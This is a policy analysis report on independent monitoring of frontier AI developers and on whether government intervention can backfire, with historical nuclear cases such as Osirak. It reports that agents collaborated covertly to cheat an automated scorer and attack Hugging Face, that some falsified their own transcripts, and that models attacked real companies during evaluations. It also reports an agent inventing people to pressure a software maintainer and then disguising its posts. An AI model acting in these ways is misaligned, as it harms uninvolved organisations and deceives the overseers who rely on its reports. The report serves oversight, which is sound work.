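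The companies could not veto the report, but they decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. A month later, when METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol, it did not have the same freedom from a veto. Each company could also leave the pilot unannounced before approving any disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers, that it seldom contested redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but it means the report would do little to help a government decide which developer to worry about most.

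### The break-in at Hugging Face

Seven weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a specified software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

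ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They worked out the correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they spent the following days trying to fake the evidence. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might help the group but would ruin their own chances.

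The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

METR was right in May that agents would overstep their bounds to finish a hard task. The upper limit it set is harder to judge. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. The agents therefore never faced a determined effort by OpenAI to shut them down during the attack. But together they reached milestones that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, which suggests that assessments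 of single agents will underestimate what many agents can do.

### Six days to read a thousand transcripts

The three outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. Their evidence was poor at first. On the first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They didn't receive a broader set until their third visit, in mid-August, when the total rose to about 1,300. Until then they had mistaken the leading agent's name for a phase of one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after two days, METR would have published this error, having seen only about a fifth of the transcripts.

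Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. According to Mother Jones, the investigator Ryan Greenblatt said afterwards that researchers lack good methods for overseeing many AI agents that work together.

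GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident it would have detected them. The transcripts are not fully reliable either, because in at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique and could not rule out subtler ones.

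OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did, what reasons they gave and how they worked together. The questions did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would be enough. They also left out two related events that OpenAI has described itself. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

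The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they had less access than METR had asked for in a proposal around the same time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wanted outside experts to run the models involved in the worst cases and examine their training data.

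OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says no other redaction was important to its conclusions. It also says its editing was influenced by knowing that the report might discourage other developers from calling in investigators, but that it stands by its findings. The report gives a regulator good evidence of what the agents did over six days in July, but much less evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

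### Why a test of the finished model could not have caught it

About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. A law requiring outside tests before every release would therefore never have applied to it. The attack also took place during an evaluation, when a developer is still finding out what a model can do.

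GPT-5.6 Sol was different, because METR had tested its final version and published the results on 26 June, twelve days before the agents found each other. But an evaluator who gives one agent one task cannot see how it behaves when hundreds of others ask for its help. The agents in July also had impossible tasks, a shared system they could use to communicate, and none of the filters against cyberattacks that customers have. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. A test of the product as OpenAI sells it could therefore have correctly reassured customers without being relevant to what happened inside the company.

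OpenAI later explained that it had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere, on models in internal use and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. It now applies its strictest security rules to all work related to cyberattacks, including evaluations. Some of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems.

### What tests leave out

GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise Apollo Research's alignment test, which made its good result harder to trust. The incidents of 2026 showed the opposite error, mistaking real systems for a test. In July, Anthropic discovered that its Mythos 5 model had attacked real computers during an evaluation. At one point the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers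 gave the year as 2026.

A model that mistakes reality for a test is dangerous, but an evaluator may not notice the danger because the model may do exactly what the evaluator asked during the test. Telling the model truthfully which systems are real would help. But if developers train models to ask whether a situation is real before they act, the models may also get better at recognising evaluations, which makes their good behaviour there less informative. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

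The tests can also be too easy. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range, at about 16 hours, where METR warns that its measurements are noisy. Suppose only five tasks in a set of 100 take longer than 16 hours. If one model solves 97 tasks and another solves 99, they differ by two results, and one of them may owe a success to luck or cheating. The scores show that both models are very capable, but not whether one could work on its own for two days and the other for two months. A developer that had promised extra safeguards above a certain level of ability would not know which model had passed that level.

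Evaluators can write harder tasks, but someone has to solve them first to establish how long they take, which is slow and expensive when each takes weeks. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, which is a bigger obstacle for it than money.

Testing a model would not reveal other dangers that lie in how a company works. A network may have an open connection that everyone believes is closed, or a company may hand over so much of its research to AI agents that its staff can no longer follow it. METR studied this second risk at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, in a project separate from the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed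 up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace was 10 points a year, the new one would be about 19.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The models responsible were unreleased, so an outsider who tested only products on sale could easily have missed it. In interviews and informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with a twofold increase in pace, unless much of the extra work does little to improve the models.

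Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings, and that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what drives the acceleration could help competitors go faster too. This is a serious argument, and it applies to almost anything a monitor could learn about the speed of AI research, so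 the public may never see the most useful findings.

### When the test does the damage

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The evaluations ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that designs cyber tests for developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

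- Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a live database. In each run its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose passwords the model then used to go further.
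- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic tried to inform the three victims on 27 July but could not reach one of them. The other two had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a later, much larger search of 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January. All four cases involved Irregular's environment.

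Irregular may also have been involved in a case at Meta. The blogger onyxdigital writes that Irregular described Meta's incident as the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. A personal blog is weak evidence for this, but even if it is wrong, few companies can build realistic cyber tests, so several developers rely on the same contractors, and one contractor's mistake can affect evaluations that look independent.

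Anthropic seems to have come to judge the incidents more harshly. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, noting that the models had pursued the goal it gave them under a false belief about where they were. In a later assessment it described severe misalignment. Both causes can be present at once, but they need different remedies. Closing the connection would have protected these victims, but it would not have changed a model that carries on after recognising that its target is real.

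Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards at the end of August, according to Reuters. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic also introduced rules for the companies that run its tests, tightened containment and monitoring, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

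### AISI's 122 runs

AISI, the British government's testing body, also had an incident that week. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attempt a security challenge, in 122 runs total. It had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually does to measure a model's full capabilities. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing escaped from a sealed environment.

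AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of actual harm. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

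| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts, files and instructions online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so the figures of 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

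AISI had also made mistakes in designing the test. In some runs the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and nobody watched the runs as they happened. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July because its general security software flagged unusual traffic. It ended all the runs within an hour. AISI admits it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough.

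Anthropic identified its own three cases, one of them involving Mythos 5, on 24 July, a day before the first unsanctioned action at AISI, and published them on 30 July. Requiring developers to warn every organisation testing their models within hours of such a discovery would probably take little effort, and testers could then disconnect their agents before anyone had finished an investigation.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is building finer controls over what they can reach. It is adding monitors that can block an action during a run, checking that every task has a permitted solution, and searching past evaluations for cases it missed. It also intends to have METR review the incident. These changes can make evaluations less realistic, because an agent in a tightly sealed network can't show everything it could do to a real one. Some loss of realism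 seems acceptable when the alternative is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

### What an alarm shows, and what silence shows

The incidents showed that current agents can deceive strangers and attack companies without anyone telling them to. Evaluators had seen hints of this in artificial scenarios, which leave open whether a model would do the same outside them. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the power of new models. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with a government institute publishing its own errors, or with developers having to tell other companies about break-ins.

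Such an alarm doesn't show how often ordinary users face the same danger, because the filters were off. It also doesn't show whether the fault lies in one model, in a contractor's network or in the way the whole industry trains agents. A minister who banned Mythos 5 because of the 17 actions would leave in place the testing arrangements under which GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved. The next step is to repeat the task in a sealed network, with clear limits, an achievable solution and the usual safeguards.

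Finding no misbehaviour is even weaker evidence, because serious misbehaviour can be rare. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or one in about 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator carrying out 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of seeing any cases. The true chance depends heavily on the set-up, since a model in a properly sealed environment can't reach anyone outside it. But developers run agents so many times that they will encounter events an ordinary evaluation almost never shows. The 44 clean runs of the other five models at AISI don't prove much either. If each run had independently carried a 6.5% risk of an unsanctioned action, all 44 would still have been clean about one time in twenty.

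How much a decision-maker can infer from a lack of reported problems also depends on who was looking and where. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training for about two months before the attack. Anthropic's case from January went unnoticed until August, and its victims had not detected the intrusions. When a monitor reports no problem, a decision-maker should find out which models and dates the monitoring covered, whether it included tests and training as well as everyday use, and whether the developer could remove a finding or withdraw before publication.

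One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had planned it in readable text and had falsified their records only in small trials. A fall in reported incidents in 2027 could mean that tests are better sealed or that agents have become better at hiding what they do.

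## The argument that intervention can cause a catastrophe

A government that reads about the incidents of July 2026 may want to stop the models involved. The argument for caution is that stopping them might leave people in greater danger than before. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Monitoring bodies are uncertain about what a model can do and about what other developers are doing.
2. Developers, rivals and states react when somebody restrains them.
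3. Some of these reactions raise the chance or the scale of a disaster.
4. The reactions are hard to foresee and hard to undo.
5. Past interventions against dangerous technologies have had this result.
6. Therefore a government needs stronger grounds for intervening than for monitoring.

The first four premises hold to some degree for almost any public policy, including a speed limit. How much caution they justify depends on how likely the harmful reactions are and how much damage they could do.

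### What uncertainty justifies

Few people dispute the first premise. AISI and METR both reported gaps in what they knew about the July incidents.

Uncertainty about a danger is no reason to ignore it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A passenger can refuse without proving that the car would crash.

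Defenders of caution can accept this and reply that a passenger who refuses a taxi knows the consequence will be a five-minute wait. A government that bans training or attacks a data centre doesn't know the consequences, because they depend on what other people do next. The taxi comparison therefore suits a short delay to a release much better than an attack.

### How developers and states react

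Companies adapt to rules as well as obeying them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how they may split up or rebrand a system to stay below a threshold, move work to another organisation or country, pass risks on to customers, or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one. Harm then decreases where the regulator is looking and may increase elsewhere.

A frontier developer can't use all of these options. It can rename a product overnight, but it can't quickly move tens of thousands of chips abroad. Its easiest response to a blocked release is to keep using the model internally, where outsiders see least. Other reactions could be more dangerous. A rival with weaker safeguards may take the lead, computing power may build up during a pause, and a state whose data centre is attacked may retaliate.

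Intervention can also make developers more careful. Anthropic added a stronger filter to Fable 5 in response to the US export controls of June 2026, and California's suit may persuade developers to run safer tests. The third premise is only that *some* reactions raise the risk, so it is easy to satisfy and does not justify a general reluctance to intervene. It does give a government a reason to list the likely reactions to a measure it is considering, including helpful ones, and to estimate their combined effect.

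### Why planners miss the consequences

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a classic account of this problem in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). His five causes apply easily to AI:

- Ignorance: people lack relevant facts or the time to collect them. A ministry may not know that a rival has a secret project.
- Error: people often assume that what worked before will work again, for example that controls designed for uranium will work for software.
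- What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest": people want the first result so much that they disregard later ones. A minister under pressure to stop one model may not ask who will replace it.
- Basic values: people feel obliged to act whatever the consequences.
- Public predictions: a forecast can change the behaviour it describes. If a monitoring body warns of an accident and the developer prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm.

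Merton did not think that unforeseen consequences had to be bad, and the economist Albert Hirschman warned against assuming that they would be. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he identified three stock arguments against reform: that it achieves the opposite of its aim (the perversity thesis), that it changes nothing (the futility thesis), and that it endangers an earlier achievement (the jeopardy thesis). Hirschman found that critics had used the perversity thesis against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state.

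The three arguments against reform that Hirschman describes in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) have obvious counterparts in AI policy: a ban will drive research underground, other countries will build the technology anyway, and lawsuits will stop developers from admitting evaluators. The first two kinds of argument don't combine well. For example, if a ban made no difference to what other countries did, it could not also provoke them into a dangerous race. Hirschman found that reformers have stock arguments too, and a claim that disaster is certain unless governments act at once deserves the same suspicion.

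A stock argument can still be correct. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy, and Hirschman calls this foresight uncanny. But Hirschman doubts that perverse effects are nearly as common as critics claim, because side effects usually cancel only part of a measure's benefit. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause some accidents, but he thinks they are quite unlikely to increase fatal accidents overall. Policymakers who proceed in small, repeated steps also have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse effect.

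Fear of perverse effects can itself do harm. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that relief encouraged idleness and so created poverty. In 1834 Parliament limited assistance to the workhouse, which it made unpleasant to deter people from applying. Riots followed, and the experience discredited the critics' argument for decades.

Hirschman's point about correction is reassuring for mild interventions in AI, such as export controls, which a government can lift within weeks. But a government cannot undo an air strike, and if an intervention led to human extinction, nobody would be left to correct it.

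### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes how a safety measure could do harm even if nobody resists or evades it. It starts with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A friend who knows she will fall should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would break her neck instead of a few bones.

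The AI version has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
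4. **Common Decency:** if we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The second and third premises concern expectations, so the argument allows that a fall from a great height may happen to do little harm. It also doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous. But a safeguard for AI may lead to a more dangerous system, because it lets a developer continue to a more powerful model.

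### Three replies to the climber argument

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism.

Optimists reject Certain Failure. It isn't enough for them to show that safeguards make disasters rarer, because a rarer disaster also tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three difficulties with this:

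- **Bottlenecking:** safeguards depend on programmers, regulators, off switches and other things that can fail, which limits how reliable they can become.
- **The Perfection Barrier:** each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, as it is harder to hit a smaller part of a dartboard. Causing damage requires no such precision.
- **Equilibrium Fluctuation:** more powerful AI could help build better safeguards. But even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes be ahead by chance, and a late lapse would do more damage than an early one.

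These difficulties make failure hard to rule out, but they don't make it certain. If the chance of failure were 1% every year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63% over a century and would approach certainty only if development continued indefinitely. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved each year, the chance of ever having a failure would stay below 2%.

Whether safeguards can improve that fast depends partly on whether they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that might defeat several kinds of safety technique at once. One is that judging a piece of work may not be much easier than producing it, which would be a problem for the many techniques that rely on feedback from people or other AI systems. Suppose a developer uses five safeguards and each fails in 20% of cases. All five fail together in about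 0.03% of cases if they fail independently, but in 20% if the same condition defeats them all. Adding safeguards therefore does little good unless they have different weaknesses.

Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail but rejecting Getting Worse, and trying to limit the damage. The same three difficulties apply, and repairing damage can be harder than preventing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond takes more precision than making one with a stone. Mitigation may also postpone failure or make its timing less predictable. If the timing becomes less predictable, the extra damage from late failures could outweigh the benefit of early ones.

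The philosophers concede one point to this reply. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so even a fall from a greater height might do less harm. Some AI safeguards may likewise both prevent accidents and limit the damage from those that occur.

Holism also takes into account what happens after the first failure, and it has three versions. In the first, people learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one, so a worse first failure could make later ones less likely. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the climber argument applies again to each later climb, and that learning faces the same bottlenecks. In the second version, the benefits AI brings before it fails are enough to justify the risk. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, because a system that can cure diseases may also be able to create them.

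The third version involves a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, since that attack now hits the town, but you should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree but doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters are coming anyway, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more money and reach its final disaster sooner.

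The village example undermines Getting Worse because it shows that the size of the first disaster can be a poor guide to the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues, however, present Holism as a challenge to the Comparison premise.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a safety measure prevents an accident that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. With or without the measure, a much more powerful system may later kill a million. The accident might shock people into preventing the later disaster, or the measure might prevent it directly.

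| Chance that the accident prevents the later disaster | Chance that the measure prevents it | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 710,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 710,000 | 600,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row the measure does harm, as in the climber argument. Its first figure is the 10,000 deaths in the accident plus 70% of a million. The second row drops the assumption that the measure can't prevent the later disaster, and the result reverses. In the third row people learn nothing from the accident, so withholding the measure only adds 10,000 deaths to the million.

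With these death tolls, the measure does harm only if the accident's chance of preventing the disaster exceeds the measure's by more than one percentage point. The result depends on Certain Failure, which sets the measure's chance at zero. Even a 2% chance that people would learn from the accident then makes the measure harmful.

There is little evidence about either chance. After the incidents of July 2026, developers made repairs and carried on, but an accident that killed 10,000 people might provoke a much stronger response.

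### Whether a pause is like chalk

The climber argument counts against some interventions and in favour of others. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the argument in the paper by Cappelen and colleagues was circular. Another, who said they had only skimmed the paper, objected that the main safety measure people advocate is a pause.

The first complaint is partly fair, because so much depends on Certain Failure. The second identifies an important limit, since a pause keeps the climber near the ground rather than helping her get higher. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible consequences of taking their argument seriously.

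The argument works better against milder measures. If a regulator makes a developer add a filter and then lets it continue to a more powerful model, the filter is like the climber's chalk. So is a repair that a developer makes after an evaluator finds a flaw. The climber argument is therefore as much a problem for monitoring as for intervention, and it can't show that intervention needs stronger grounds than monitoring.

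A pause that only some developers observe again raises the problem of how others will react. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers the extreme proposal of building nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, and rejects it because the benefits of better systems are so large that many developers would probably build them anyway.

### What history would have to show

The fifth premise rests on precedents such as Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. To support the premise, a precedent has to show that the intervention caused the disaster that followed. Merton warned that it is difficult to establish which consequences result from an action.

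To judge whether an intervention backfired, a historian would need to estimate what would have happened without it. Government records might show what leaders planned beforehand and whether they changed their plans in response. Similar programmes that nobody attacked or banned could serve as a comparison. If a country already intended to build a weapon and did so on its original schedule, the intervention failed but did not backfire.

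The choice of cases matters just as much. Suppose governments intervened 100 times and ten of those interventions backfired. A historian who studied only those ten would find a backfire every time, although the true rate was 10%. Estimating the rate requires listing all interventions of a certain kind before looking at how they ended. Successes are easy to miss, because a disaster that didn't happen leaves few records.

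Even a famous case of intervention backfiring may not have happened. In 1936 Colombia passed a law meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. According to most local accounts, it led landowners to evict their tenants, which left the tenants worse off. Hirschman examined the record and concluded that these accounts were unfair and that the law had several useful results. Conservatives and radicals had both repeated the story, so such claims need checking even when political opponents agree on them.

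This standard may be too high for events that are rare or secret. A single well-documented case is still useful because it shows that a particular reaction is possible and that a government should look for it. It doesn't show how common the reaction is or whether it would occur with AI.

### Costly and catastrophic backfire

An intervention can be expensive without backfiring. The export controls of June 2026 cost Anthropic business, but that loss did not in itself make AI more dangerous.

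An intervention that backfires can raise the risk but do only limited damage. For example, a ban might drive researchers to a developer with weaker safeguards, whose model then helps criminals steal from thousands of people. A catastrophic backfire would kill huge numbers of people or permanently damage civilisation, for instance if an attack on a data centre started a major war. The 10,000 deaths in the climber argument are a convenient lower limit for a catastrophe, though any exact figure is arbitrary.

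Evidence that regulated companies often move harmful work elsewhere supports a warning about costly backfires, but it is little help in estimating how likely a ban is to cause a war. A catastrophic backfire could still be a good reason to avoid an intervention even if it were very unlikely, provided that not intervening carried a smaller risk of catastrophe.

No AI intervention is publicly known to have caused a catastrophe, including the export controls of June and the pauses that developers imposed on some of their own work after July. But these measures were brief and fairly mild, so they provide little evidence about bans or attacks. Some effects could also take years to appear. If an order led another state to start a secret project, outsiders might never connect the two.

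### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that monitoring be less likely than intervention to cause serious harm. This is usually so, since reading a developer's records provokes fewer people than closing its data centre. But the attack on Hugging Face and the 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI all began in evaluations. A monitoring body therefore needs strong grounds for giving a dangerous model access to the open internet, probably stronger than a government needs to ask for a two-week delay.

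## Attacks on programmes and bans without inspection

Most of the historical evidence that interventions can backfire concerns two kinds. In one, a state bombs another state's weapons programme and the target builds a larger one in secret. In the other, governments ban a weapon without appointing anyone to check compliance, and one of them goes on making it. The danger in both is that the work continues where monitoring bodies can no longer see it.

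### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Saddam Hussein had called its purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Supporters of the attack believe it kept Iraq from getting the bomb until the Gulf War of 1991, and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years.

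The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that the attack on Osiraq had much to delay. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, though estimates of its output differed widely. The last column of the table uses the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 8 kg |
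|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| The CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the reactor every day. To make plutonium for one weapon, its staff would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. This would have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

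Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought Iraq could get around the inspections. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had made the building unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But his case depends on France remaining strict. France shipped about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium to Iraq in 1980, and did not insist on a fuel less useful for weapons until December 1981, six months after the attack.

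Critics of the attack also make the stronger claim that it created the danger it was meant to remove. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

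Saddam committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Writers on Osirak often repeat another estimate, that the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion, or more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. Neither estimate measures progress towards a bomb. Enriching uranium takes many more people and machines than running a French-supplied reactor, so part of the growth reflects how much harder the attack had made Iraq's task.

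It is also unclear what Iraq was doing before 1981. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Osirak was meant to give Iraq know-how for a later reactor that no inspector would visit. This was far less than a programme with thousands of staff, but it makes it unlikely that Iraq would have lost interest if Israel had not attacked the reactor. The attack probably turned a slow, unfocused effort into a determined one. Iraq's war with Iran, which lasted until 1988, gave Saddam a further motive, and nobody can precisely separate its effect from that of the attack.

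Iraq never finished a bomb because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues that Israel's 1981 attack had delayed Iraq's programme just long enough for the war to stop it. He and Braut-Hegghammer could both be right, since an attack can make a country more determined and still delay its programme. But Israel could not have known that Saddam would provoke a coalition into destroying his programme, so the outcome is weak support for attacking reactors as a policy.

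### The Syrian reactor

Israel attacked again on 6 September 2007, destroying a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States said the building was a reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and put up a new building. It did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

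The risks looked considerable beforehand. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an article from an Israeli research institute on the lessons of both attacks, warns that the target may respond with anything up to all-out war, particularly when the two countries share a border. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence probably made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

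Braut-Hegghammer suggests a possible reason why Syria and Iraq reacted differently, which is that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding another supplier. One that is close to producing its own nuclear material may either give up or try harder. A state that can already produce it needs less time to rebuild, and an attack may convince its leaders that they need the bomb. Syria's heavy dependence on foreign help would put it in the first group, but Iraq in 1981 had also imported its reactor. Few people now wish the Syrian reactor had survived, because the country fell into civil war in 2011 and the Islamic State later held the area around the site.

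The attack on Syria's reactor did little harm to inspections because Syria had never told inspectors about it. But inspectors had been visiting Iraq's Osirak reactor and had accounted for its fuel before it was bombed. Bombing a declared site like Osirak can end an inspection that was working.

By 2011 there had arguably been only three limited attacks aimed at a nuclear programme, counting the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* widens the comparison to cases in which governments considered bombing a facility. The United States considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War but did not. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and no nuclear war followed. One such case can't settle the matter either, but anyone weighing the harm done by attacks should also consider what happened when governments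 held back.

### Iran since June 2025

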